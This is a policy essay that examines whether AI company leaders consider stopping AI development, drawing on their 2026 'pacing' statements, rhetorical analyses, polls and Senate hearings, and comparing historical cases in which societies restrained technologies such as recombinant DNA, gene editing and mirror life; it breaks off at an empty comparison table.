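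Amodei said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He wrote that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or place the technology "in the hands of authoritarian powers". The first objection is that stopping is undesirable, while the second depends on the prediction that someone else would continue. But he left open the option of not pursuing recursive self-improvement, writing that companies should pursue it "very carefully, if at all".

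Leaders of rival companies backed him within days. "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," Altman wrote on X the same day, according to The Indian Express. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that the details needed work but "the direction is correct for meeting this critical moment". Musk also supported the call, which was less of a change for him. He had signed a 2023 letter asking for an actual pause, and he was the only one of the four who had publicly asked every laboratory to halt.

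Over the following days, Altman explained how far he would go. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026) reported that he accepted a shift towards safety would have drawbacks, but thought them worth accepting to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), he said that safety must determine how fast OpenAI moves, whatever the business pressure. But in Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Altman also said that pacing does not mean an end to innovation, and warned against both losing control of powerful systems and letting a few organisations hold all the power that AI brings. A slowdown that left one company far ahead would increase the danger of concentrated power.

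President Trump refused, saying "Whoever wins AI wins," Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* attributes his refusal to fear of losing ground to China. This is an argument that slowing down would be undesirable if China did not, and it gives no reason to reject a slowdown that China joined. Altman seems to have recognized this. Alberto reports that he replied, "But you could win the Nobel Peace Prize, tho," which makes sense only if Altman thought Trump could negotiate something.

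Amodei shares Trump's worry about China but draws a different conclusion. He argued that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he wanted tighter limits on China's access to advanced chips, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. According to Alberto, the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance.

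### "Both infeasible and undesirable"

In November Altman said he thought it would be "very bad" if companies and the rest of the world treated the next four years like the last four. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that he and Brockman also strongly rejected the idea of gradually handing control to AI.

Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, contains the clearest rejection of a stop by any of these leaders. He calls a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and gives three reasons: "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", AI has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. He adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

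None of these reasons shows that a stop is infeasible, meaning that governments could not agree on one or enforce it. The first explains why the democracies should not stop alone. It bears on feasibility only if authoritarian states would refuse to stop too, which Amodei doesn't argue in that passage. The benefits of AI are a reason to think a stop is undesirable. The belief that people can build AI safely answers one argument for stopping, but it doesn't show that a stop would fail or do harm.

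Under the proviso, Anthropic would stop if it decided that safe AI was impossible, even though authoritarian states might well then build AI first, which is the outcome that the first reason is meant to prevent. So Amodei must think that building unsafe AI would be worse than losing the race, at least for his own company. He also remembers asking himself, years before he founded Anthropic, whether to work in the field at all, which a person who holds the forward-only view would not treat as an open question. But he names no test that would change his mind, and thezvi sees no explanation of why Amodei expects to notice if safe AI were impossible, and then stop.

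thezvi also asks what Amodei would think of an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. As thezvi reads it, the point about authoritarian states concerns a pause by America or by Anthropic alone. If that were the only objection, Amodei could say that he would support a pause if everyone joined. thezvi suspects that he would oppose even that one, and wants him to say so and to defend it on his other two grounds.

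Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, disagrees with Amodei about whether to pause before negotiating. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) says he would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing. Lifland shares the worry about authoritarian states that leads Amodei to reject a pause altogether, but he would negotiate to find out whether it is justified.

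The general position on stopping has changed less since 2023 than the calls for a slowdown suggest. Amodei's "infeasible and undesirable" is nearly the same as OpenAI's statement that a stop was neither possible nor desirable. His position is broader, because he also rules out a pause, while OpenAI ruled out only a permanent stop. The timing has changed, though, because in 2023 OpenAI described a slowdown as something developers might need one day, and by late 2026 the heads of both companies thought developers needed one now.

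Altman's language changed more than Amodei's. Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman wrote on X, "We need limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people." In the full post, printed by NDTV Profit, he said the limits could rise as safety measures improve and people become more capable. He admitted that this was "not a natural position for me to be excited about" and ended, "I love technology, and I love technological acceleration, but I love people more." In an accompanying statement, OpenAI gave its belief that people must remain in control of the future as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit it.

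Altman still wants smarter AI and is not calling for a stop, but he now says that society will have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become. In 2019 he said that technology happens because it is possible. The kind of limit he now proposes would mean not building something that is possible, at least for a while.

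## What do leaders' statements prove?

Critics often quote remarks like these as proof that the people who build AI never consider the option of not building it. A remark could be evidence of what the speaker believes, what the speaker's company will do, what people in the field think, or what is possible. These can easily differ. The head of a company might privately wish that nobody would build superintelligence, keep building it because investors expect it, employ researchers who disagree about it, and be wrong about whether a treaty would hold.

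### What the speaker believes

*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) presents the most careful version of the criticism. It uses the concept of a sociotechnical imaginary, a shared, publicly performed picture of a desirable future to be reached through technology. Jasanoff and Kim developed the concept to study countries such as South Korea, whose government tied national development to nuclear power. An imaginary also includes a view of who should be in charge. Once enough people take the picture for granted, the decisions behind it start to look inevitable.

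Barkett applies this to companies, through a close reading of two essays from the autumn of 2024: Altman's "The Intelligence Age", which runs to about a thousand words, and Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace", which is ten times as long. Barkett finds the same four rhetorical moves in both:

- **Self-exemption.** The author disowns the role of prophet and then prophesies. Amodei writes that he dislikes it when AI leaders talk like prophets leading their people to salvation, and goes on to predict the defeat of most diseases and a doubling of the human lifespan.
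- **Naturalisation.** The author presents AI as the next stage of history. Altman's list runs from the Stone Age through the Agricultural and Industrial Ages to the Intelligence Age.
- **Qualified acknowledgement.** The author admits a risk and moves straight on to why the optimistic forecast holds anyway. Altman grants that the story will not be entirely positive in a sentence that ends by urging people to work out the risks for the sake of a tremendous upside.
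- **Implicit indispensability.** The author describes a future that people can reach only with the help of companies like his own, while hardly mentioning that company, its rivals or its investors.

Barkett concludes that the essays do not argue against futures in which AI develops at a different pace or under different institutions; such futures "simply do not appear". Altman and Amodei run competing companies and have good reasons to sound different, so Barkett thinks their shared role, and not just their personalities, leads them to make the same rhetorical moves.

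Barkett's description of the essays is mostly convincing, though the evidence that Amodei treats AI as inevitable is thin. The passage Barkett relies on is about politics. Amodei writes that humanity was already heading towards democracy and the rule of law, "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency", and that AI offers an opportunity to get there sooner. Someone could believe this and still think people might decide not to build AI. Barkett also notices that Amodei concedes people have choices left to make when he closes by writing about playing a small role in making this future real.

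The essays are much weaker evidence of what the leaders had considered. Amodei set out to describe what powerful AI could do if things went well, so he could have considered not building it and still left that option out. There is also direct evidence that these leaders considered abstaining. In 2023, OpenAI discussed stopping AI development forever and rejected the idea, and Amodei recalls asking himself, before he founded Anthropic, whether to work in the field at all. A critic can still fairly complain that they dismissed the option in a few sentences.

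Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, used a larger sample. The doctrine is an excessive trust in technology as the best way to solve complicated social problems. Pérez-Urbina listed 19 executives and investors with great power over AI, gathered 32 articles, blog posts and book chapters by people on the list, and chose 14, two by each of the seven people who had written most substantially on the subject. The 14 texts date from 2017 to 2025.

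Pérez-Urbina then labelled sentences as favouring or opposing the doctrine, gave the more forceful kinds double weight, and adjusted for the text's length. A text's adherence score is its points for the doctrine minus its points against. Its balance score is the smaller of those two totals divided by their sum, so it runs from 0 for a completely one-sided text to 0.5 for an evenly split one. In a worked example, a 2,000-word text has six sentences that call technology the driver of progress, which count double, and four that put efficiency first, which count once. Per thousand words, that makes 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8 points. Pro-doctrine replies to worries about AI add 2 more, for a total of 10. If the text also has 5 points against the doctrine, its adherence is 5 and its balance is one third.

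Some of the results support Barkett. In ten of the 14 texts, the writer described a near-utopian future and presented technology as the main or inevitable driver of progress. In 13 of the 14, the writer acknowledged a risk and then justified it, played it down or proposed a technical fix. Only Andreessen, in his manifesto, acknowledged no risks.

But Pérez-Urbina also found that these people do not share one outlook. Altman's "The Intelligence Age" is among the texts most strongly in favour of the doctrine. Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace" is what Pérez-Urbina calls benign techno-optimism, in which the writer has very high hopes but denies that progress is automatic and proposes solutions that don't depend mainly on technology. Barkett was struck by how alike the same two essays are, but Barkett examined the order of the argument, while Pérez-Urbina counted kinds of sentence. Still, the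 two analyses would give a reader different answers about what Amodei believes. Pérez-Urbina adds that the benign type may just be a more sophisticated way of keeping the industry in charge.

Five of the seven authors also scored higher in their later text than in their earlier one. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, explained in 2020 why his company thought AI needed regulation, and in 2025 he wrote about a golden age of innovation. Pérez-Urbina warns that such changes may reflect the occasion and the audience rather than a change of mind. Pichai wrote the later text for a summit in Paris where governments were promoting AI. Amodei's most cautious text in the sample is a speech for a summit on AI safety, where any speaker would try to sound careful.

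Pérez-Urbina left out social media posts and interviews, so the sample includes nothing by Elon Musk, the only one of the 19 who signed the March 2023 open letter asking for a pause. Pérez-Urbina also didn't label whether a writer discusses stopping. The scores measure enthusiasm for technology, which may well go with a refusal to think about abstention, but Pérez-Urbina didn't test that.

### What the company will do

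Even a leader's sincere statement is a poor predictor of what the company will do. In the same essay, Amodei called a pause infeasible and undesirable and announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model. These are consistent, because a short delay by one company is very different from a general stop. But someone who had read only the first remark would probably not have predicted the delay.

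The forecasts also go out of date. In 2019, Altman said that technology happens because it is possible. A reader would not have expected him to ask, seven years later, for limits on how smart AI may become. Anyone who relied on Pichai's 2020 article would have been wrong in the opposite direction.

An executive's request for a binding rule that would cost the company money is better evidence of what the company is willing to do than a general remark about progress. A conditional promise is weaker evidence when the person who makes it also decides whether the condition has been met. For example, Amodei promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but this doesn't require Anthropic to do anything until its own view changes.

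Pérez-Urbina argues that outsiders should compare what these companies say with what they do, for example by checking whether a safety commitment affects product design, whether a company that praises regulation lobbies against it, and whether promises of shared prosperity match how the company treats its own workers. Statements about abstention are best compared with decisions in which the company had a serious reason to stop and a lot to lose by stopping. A company that has never faced such a decision hasn't shown much about whether it would stop.

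### What the field and the public think

The heads of the largest companies are an unusual sample of the people who work on AI, and others in the field do consider stopping. Musk was the only one of the 19 people on Pérez-Urbina's list who signed the 2023 letter, but many researchers and other experts signed it too, and a group of researchers has since proposed a ten-year stop.

It is much harder to say how common the view is among researchers. People choose whether to sign a letter, and a list of signatures doesn't show how many others read it and disagreed. It is also unclear what not signing means. Amodei, for example, thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because of the timing. Surveys avoid some of these problems only if enough people respond, and few responded to one of the expert surveys Bostrom used.

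People who want to continue aren't the only ones who talk of a fixed course. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares one manifesto-like text from each of three camps: one by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that superintelligence could wipe out humanity; Andreessen's manifesto; and one by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which belongs to a group of critics more concerned with harms that AI already does, such as surveillance and racial bias. The paper examines what future each author hopes for or fears, whose interests and values come first, what role science plays, and how much people can change the outcome.

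An analysis of texts by MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR found determinism in all three. MIRI treats catastrophe as virtually certain unless governments halt or strictly control AI development. Andreessen presents free markets and new technology as the only way to prosperity. DAIR openly rejects determinism but still expects AI to deepen existing inequalities unless people radically change how research is done.

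Oldenburg and Papyshev use the word "determinism" very broadly. A doctor who says a disease will be fatal without an operation is making a conditional prediction, not a fatalistic one, and the texts by MIRI and DAIR use "unless" in the same way. MIRI wants the world to build an off switch for AI development, and DAIR defends the right to refuse to build a harmful system, so both are open to some kind of abstention. Oldenburg and Papyshev also analyze only one text per camp, which is too little to show how a whole camp talks, and they themselves call their analysis a snapshot.

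But the comparison does count against the critics' inference. MIRI describes AI as rushing towards a fixed end and still asks governments to halt it, so a company leader who uses similar language hasn't necessarily ruled out a halt. Money alone is also less likely to explain such language, because people with no AI model to sell use it too.

Public opinion is easier to measure, at least in the United States, and most Americans think AI is advancing too fast. In February 2026, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported that 63 per cent of adults held this view, while 19 per cent thought the pace was about right, 2 per cent thought it was too slow and 16 per cent were not sure. In a YouGov (2026) poll of 9 to 11 May, 71 per cent said AI was advancing too fast. In October, the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing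 too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported that 64 per cent chose "too fast", 27 per cent "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow" in a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC.

Almost the same share of Americans answered "too fast" in February and October, although the attack on Hugging Face and the companies' calls for a slowdown came in between. This suggests most Americans held this opinion before the companies' chief executives did. It doesn't prove that nobody changed their mind over the summer, because different pollsters asked slightly different questions, and Pew counted people who were not sure separately.

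The polls differ on who worries most, so claims about which groups want a slowdown need more care than the overall figure. In late May YouGov found that majorities of Democrats (71 per cent), independents (59 per cent) and Republicans (66 per cent) thought AI was advancing too quickly. In the October poll only about half of Republicans thought so, compared with about three-quarters of Democrats. YouGov also found adults under 45 more relaxed about the pace than older people, while the October poll found people under 30 more concerned than people over 60.

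A person who thinks AI is moving too fast may want anything from a safety test to a permanent ban. YouGov came closer to asking about a complete stop when it surveyed 2,051 US adults for CBS News on 16 to 18 September 2026. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that very few people thought AI should be stopped completely, and that people generally preferred to slow it down. Most thought the United States needs AI to be competitive and must develop it faster than China, and people also expected medical and scientific breakthroughs.

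This is close to what Altman and Amodei said that September, when they called for slower progress but not for a halt. A critic therefore can't claim that the leaders are ignoring a popular demand to give up all AI. The public's position has the same difficulty as theirs, since a country can't easily slow down and still move faster than its rival unless the rival slows down too. In the October poll, though, about eight in ten adults said it was highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China. Many people might therefore accept competing less with China in exchange for more control over AI, but the pollsters didn't ask them to choose.

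Pollsters should ask about superintelligence separately. Someone who would hate to lose chatbots and medical software might still support a ban on systems far more capable than any person, and a question about stopping AI completely would not show this. The Future of Life Institute, the group behind the 2023 pause letter, published a survey by Bryson Gillette, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The firm interviewed 2,000 US adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025 about the risks and benefits of advanced AI, how society should govern its development, and their overall position. The margin of error of 2.2 percentage points covers chance in picking the sample but not the effect of the wording, which could matter a great deal on this subject. For example, a question that offers only "faster" or "slower" can't identify people who would reject "never" but might accept "not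 until it is safe".

All these polls are American, so they can't show what people in China or Europe would accept. Majority support can make it easier for a government to try a stop, but it can't prove that a stop would work.

### What is possible

Leaders' statements influence policy most when legislators treat them as evidence of what is possible. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach sorted the testimony into themes and found three ideas that industry witnesses often put forward and senators took up: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies must lead so that AI carries American values.

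Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, raised the idea of a pause himself and noted that some experts wanted one, but said, "I don't think it's going to happen." He compared the situation to a gold rush with hardly any law enforcers. Leach sees this as an example of belief in inevitability persuading legislators that they can't slow AI down.

Blumenthal had at least briefly considered a pause before setting it aside, but his reason was odd. He thought there would be no pause because there were no rules and everybody was racing, yet writing rules is a senator's job. If enough senators predict that no pause will happen and so don't draft one, their prediction will come true, but that won't show that a pause was impossible.

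When the head of a leading AI company says that a stop is infeasible, one of the obstacles is that the company does not intend to stop. The statement is partly a forecast and partly an announcement of what the speaker will do. The announcement is not evidence about what governments could make companies do.

Leach claims more broadly that the industry shaped how senators understood AI. That may be right, but the hearings can't prove it. One of Leach's examples is the image of the genie that can't be put back in the bottle, which William Dally of Nvidia used at the third hearing. Senator Cory Booker had already used it at the first. He may have picked it up from the industry elsewhere or thought of it himself, since the phrase is common. Leach is also inconsistent about the industry's share of the witnesses, at one point counting its representatives as ten of sixteen participants, although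 21 people testified.

Grand promises also came from outside industry. Stuart Russell, a computer science professor, estimated the cash value of AI that matches human intelligence at $14 quadrillion or more. Russell had signed the letter asking for a pause, as had Yoshua Bengio, another academic witness at the hearing. Someone can evidently think AI would be enormously valuable and still want developers to stop for a while.

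Leach also sees a contradiction in the industry's testimony, because witnesses called AI inevitable but warned that heavy regulation would hold it back. These claims sometimes do conflict, but a company can consistently argue that somebody will build AI and that strict American rules would only change which country does. That argument needs evidence about what other countries would do, not just the assertion that AI is inevitable.

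None of this shows that the leaders are wrong about what is possible. They have money at stake, but that doesn't make their claims false. Companies that sell smoke alarms profit from the true belief that house fires kill. Barkett accepts this, and argues that Altman's and Amodei's visions can't replace a wider public discussion, not that they are wrong about AI. The same reasoning applies to the Future of Life Institute, which wanted a pause before it published its poll. That is a good reason to read the poll's questions closely, but not to assume that the answers are false.

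People have less reason to take a speaker's word for a claim when the speaker has an interest in it, but they can still judge the reasons given. For example, anyone can check OpenAI's point about falling costs without trusting OpenAI. The speaker's expertise also matters. The head of an AI company probably knows better than almost anybody how fast the models are improving, but has no special knowledge of whether inspectors could verify a treaty or whether the Chinese government would sign one.

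### What evidence would make the inference sound?

To show that leaders never consider abstention, critics would need to know what leaders say when they aren't writing for the public. Board minutes, internal emails and testimony under oath could show whether anyone proposed stopping and what happened to the proposal. The relevant public documents are those in which someone who took abstention seriously would have to discuss it, such as a company's plan for what to do if a model proves dangerous. Interviewers could also put thezvi's question to Amodei and ask whether he would support a pause that everyone joined. Even a refusal to answer would be more informative than an essay about curing diseases that doesn't mention the option.

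The critics also need to compare AI leaders' essays with essays by the leaders of other companies. Drug companies, for example, regularly abandon drugs that turn out to be unsafe. If their chief executives usually mention this in hopeful essays about the future of medicine, AI leaders' silence about stopping is suspicious. If they don't, such silence is normal in this kind of essay. Barkett admits to having no example of a company in the same position whose leader writes differently, and proposes reading essays by the heads of other AI companies, which would be a start.

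Whether these essays make readers less willing to consider alternatives is also an open question. Barkett and Pérez-Urbina both acknowledge that they studied the texts and not the readers. Reporters covering the October poll met people with opposite reactions. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who fears for his job, felt he could do nothing to control AI: "It's going to evolve." Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, was frustrated by the argument that America has to build AI because China is building it. An experiment could test the essays' effect by giving one group Altman's essay and another group an unrelated one, then asking both whether a pause is possible.

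To learn what AI researchers as a whole think, somebody would have to survey a random sample of them, get most of them to reply, and ask separately about slower progress, a pause that all countries joined, and a ban on superintelligence alone. Without separate questions, researchers who favour only one of these would look like supporters or opponents of all three.

Leaders' statements cannot prove that abstaining from AI development is impossible, even if every executive, researcher and senator agreed that it was. Whether it is possible depends on what governments and companies do when they try to give up something valuable, and on whether anyone can catch those who cheat.

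## Have societies given up valuable technologies before?

There are many possible examples of societies refusing a valuable technology, and one clear case would refute the claim that nobody ever does. It is much harder to find a case that resembles AI, in which several rivals could each gain a great deal by going ahead and all held back for a long time. Researchers interested in AI have compiled three collections of cases, each using different criteria for what counts.

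### The collections

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, the researcher Katja Grace (2022) lists technologies that she guesses are very valuable but that people have developed far more slowly than they could have because of worries about safety or ethics. Her examples include nuclear energy, fracking, human cloning and genetically modified food. She writes that American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection kills about 500,000 people a year worldwide. She adds that progress can be slow even when nobody resists it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody tried hard to make a drug from it until 1939. She concludes that people make real choices about technology, against economic forces that are "feebler than commonly thought".

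AI Impacts, the research group that published Grace's essay, later studied cases in detail under a stricter definition. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* counts only cases in which somebody gave up a technology they could expect to profit from, and did so because of harms that would not directly affect them. A company that drops a product because it might burn down the company's own factory doesn't qualify. The group has investigated three cases: nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate, here to offset global warming) and human challenge trials, in which researchers infect volunteers to test a vaccine.

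Geoengineering has the largest gap between cost and benefit. According to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation*, spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere would cost $1–10 billion a year and could be worth $1–10 trillion a year to the world by mid-century. No large country does it, because nobody has done enough research to know that the risks are small. Most climate scientists oppose that research and campaigners have blocked experiments, so the evidence that might settle the matter has not been gathered. Such a taboo can weaken quickly, according to Korzekwa's *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (2023). After the influential climate scientist Paul Crutzen published a paper on the idea in 2006, the number of papers on it grew more than twentyfold in two years.

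These estimates are rough. Korzekwa writes that using challenge trials to roll out covid vaccines faster might have saved many thousands of lives, while AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives a range of 100,000 to a million.

*Paths Untaken*, which the legal scholar Matthijs Maas published in Verfassungsblog in 2022, lists technologies that societies delayed or gave up. Some of the delays were unintended. English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Other cases were deliberate decisions, many of them about weapons. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned radiological "death dust", and Edward Teller's planned bomb, 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built. Maas has since put his list at about 160 candidates, and he thinks many of them need much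 more analysis. Some will probably turn out not to belong on it. He attributes the decline of early electric cars to buyers who found petrol cars more masculine and better for touring, but the batteries of the time also stored very little energy.

Six better-documented cases follow, because a long list can't show how a refusal worked or whether anybody cheated. The cases range from a halt of a few months to a treaty more than fifty years old.

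### Recombinant DNA

By the early 1970s biologists could join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to insert DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He put the experiment off after colleagues worried that the bacterium might spread cancer. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and on joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can multiply in bacteria.

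About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed to resume most recombinant DNA research, with stricter safeguards for experiments they judged riskier, and not to do the most dangerous ones. One safeguard was to use bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main public funder of medical research, issued similar guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the next few years.

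The general halt lasted about seven months, with no known breach. The few laboratories that could do the work depended on the same funders and read one another's papers, so anyone who broke the halt would have had trouble publishing. But discipline slipped once researchers were competing for a result. In 1977 a San Francisco team racing to clone the rat insulin gene used a DNA carrier that NIH had not yet certified. The team later said it had destroyed the clones.

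### Biological weapons

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969. His advisers thought that a country with nuclear weapons had little use for them, and that developing them would show poorer countries a cheap way to kill large numbers of people. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons. More than 180 countries have joined. The convention has no inspectors, but a member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

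The Soviet government joined the convention but secretly expanded its programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, deaths the authorities blamed on bad meat. Western governments had little solid information until a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

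This story is discouraging for anyone who hopes to stop AI by treaty, because the Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale for well over a decade. But it is also evidence against the idea that one country's cheating forces every other country to follow. In the early 1980s, American officials openly accused the Soviet Union of cheating, yet the United States did not rebuild its biological arsenal. It didn't need to, because it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A country that feared falling behind in AI might have no substitute for AI.

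### Editing the genes of future children

Changes to an embryo's DNA can pass to all its descendants. Many countries forbid doctors to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and some have done so since the 1990s. At a 2015 summit, scientists from several countries called it irresponsible to go ahead before the safety questions were settled and society broadly agreed. Grace thinks human genetic modification would make countries more competitive, yet almost none pursue it, even though they haven't negotiated an agreement to hold back.

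In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child with edited genes was born later. He had worked largely in secret, and scientists around the world condemned him. A Chinese court found that his team had forged ethics documents, and in December 2019 it sentenced him to three years in prison. When a Russian biologist said in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos too, Russia's health ministry called the idea premature.

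One determined team was able to break the norm against creating gene-edited babies. The breach did not start a race, though, and the Chinese government, which might have claimed a national first, punished the lead scientist instead. Little was at stake commercially, because most couples who carry a genetic disease can already avoid passing it on by screening embryos, so editing offered few parents anything they couldn't get more safely. If editing could reliably make children more intelligent, the norm would be much harder to uphold.

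### Making viruses more dangerous

Gain-of-function research gives a microbe new abilities, often so that scientists can judge how dangerous it might become in nature. Akst's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* reports that two groups made headlines in 2012 by making H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which led to a year-long moratorium on H5N1 research.

On 17 October, the U.S. government (2014) announced a broader halt, stopping new funding for projects likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals through the air. It only asked scientists with other funding or existing federal grants to pause such work voluntarily. The head of a funding agency could exempt work that was urgently necessary for public health or national security. Officials planned to finish a review and adopt a new policy in less than a year, but took more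 than three years, until NIH lifted the pause in its *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017).

The US pause on funding gain-of-function research affected 21 publicly funded projects, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. It delayed some of the work but did not end it. The US health department, HHS, later reported on three projects it had reviewed under the replacement rules, including two the pause had affected. In CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*, Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had led one of the bird flu studies, said his team would now propose the experiments it had been unable to do.

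Whether everybody complied with the pause depends on how its scope is defined. It covered a proposal only if officials expected the work to produce a more dangerous virus, and an informal NIH committee advised on which proposals met that test. A rule based on what an experiment is likely to produce gives a lot of power to the people who make that prediction. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, an account by a campaign group, describes hybrid coronaviruses built in Wuhan, some of which later proved more harmful in mice with some human genes. Critics dispute officials' testimony that such work fell outside the rules.

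The restrictions have since returned in a stricter form. President Trump ordered a crackdown in May 2025, and Axios' *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research* (2025) reported that researchers who broke the rules could lose federal life-science grants for up to five years. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, indefinitely bars federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function work. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called this the first explicit prohibition.

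Under the new policy, scientists must declare in writing whether their proposals fall under the ban, and an independent body may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a proposal does not. A team whose research unexpectedly falls under the ban must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. But the policy can't stop privately funded work, which its drafters say would take further legislation. Even some scientists who want tighter rules fear that the vague wording will cause confusion, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

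### Nuclear power

No treaty forbids nuclear power, and many countries use it. Others have refused it or made it very expensive. AI Impacts dates the resistance from 1964, when a Californian utility cancelled a plant at Bodega Bay. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and Germany decided in 2011, after the accident at Fukushima, to close its reactors. Korzekwa estimates that such decisions lead to losses of up to tens of billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year in some cases, partly because coal smoke kills people.

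Until about 1970, each doubling of the world's nuclear capacity cut construction costs by a steady fraction, as usually happens with a new technology. After that, American costs rose. Korzekwa blames safety regulation for a tenfold increase in the cost of US plants, though high interest rates and badly run projects surely contributed. With fewer plants under construction, engineers had fewer chances to learn to build them cheaply, which made nuclear power even less attractive. In France, where costs rose much more slowly, nuclear power became the main source of electricity.

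Korzekwa thinks regulators held firm partly because the public blames them for accidents but not for the lost benefits of plants that were never built. Their job was also easier because nobody can build a nuclear power station in secret.

A refusal like this can weaken when demand changes. Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the site of the worst American nuclear accident, is due to restart by 2028 to supply Microsoft's data centres, as Prospect reported.

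### Mirror life

Many biological molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves, but life uses almost exclusively one form of each. Proteins, for example, consist almost entirely of "left-handed" building blocks. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has made one, but Glickstein (2026) estimates in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that scientists might be able to in 10 to 30 years.

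In December 2024 a group of scientists, 38 of them according to CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*, warned against trying to create mirror bacteria. Immune systems would probably fail to recognise these bacteria, and the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not attack them. They could then cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. Several of the scientists had regarded mirror organisms as a long-term goal but changed their minds after studying the danger, according to *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, a Straits Times article by scientists from the National University of Singapore.

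Institutions began to act in 2026. In March the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers called the risks of mirror organisms "extraordinarily high", and UNESCO's bioethics committee has joined many scientists in calling for a global moratorium. A US policy from July classifies creating mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, so federal money can't pay for it. But there is no binding global ban, and private funders can still support the work in many places.

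There is also no agreement on where to draw the line. Mirror-image molecules are useful because the body breaks them down slowly, and more than 20 approved medicines contain at least one mirror-image building block. Scientists want to keep that research and give up only mirror organisms, but the same techniques lead towards both. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, quotes a synthetic biologist who says pretty much everyone agrees on the danger, but still finds prevention harder than one might expect. Cara (2026), in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, reports that some of the scientists who expect mirror organisms to become possible have been pushing to ban such research or at least restrict it heavily.

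A RAND strategy, summarised in Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, starts from the fact that creating mirror life anywhere could endanger everybody. Governments would have to act before the first organism exists, because containment may be impossible afterwards. RAND therefore advises the United States to work with China from the start, since a bloc of allies acting alone might provoke the competition it wanted to avoid.

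### The cases side by side

| Case | What people gave up | Who was bound | How anyone checked | How long it lasted | Breaches | Why it held or failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
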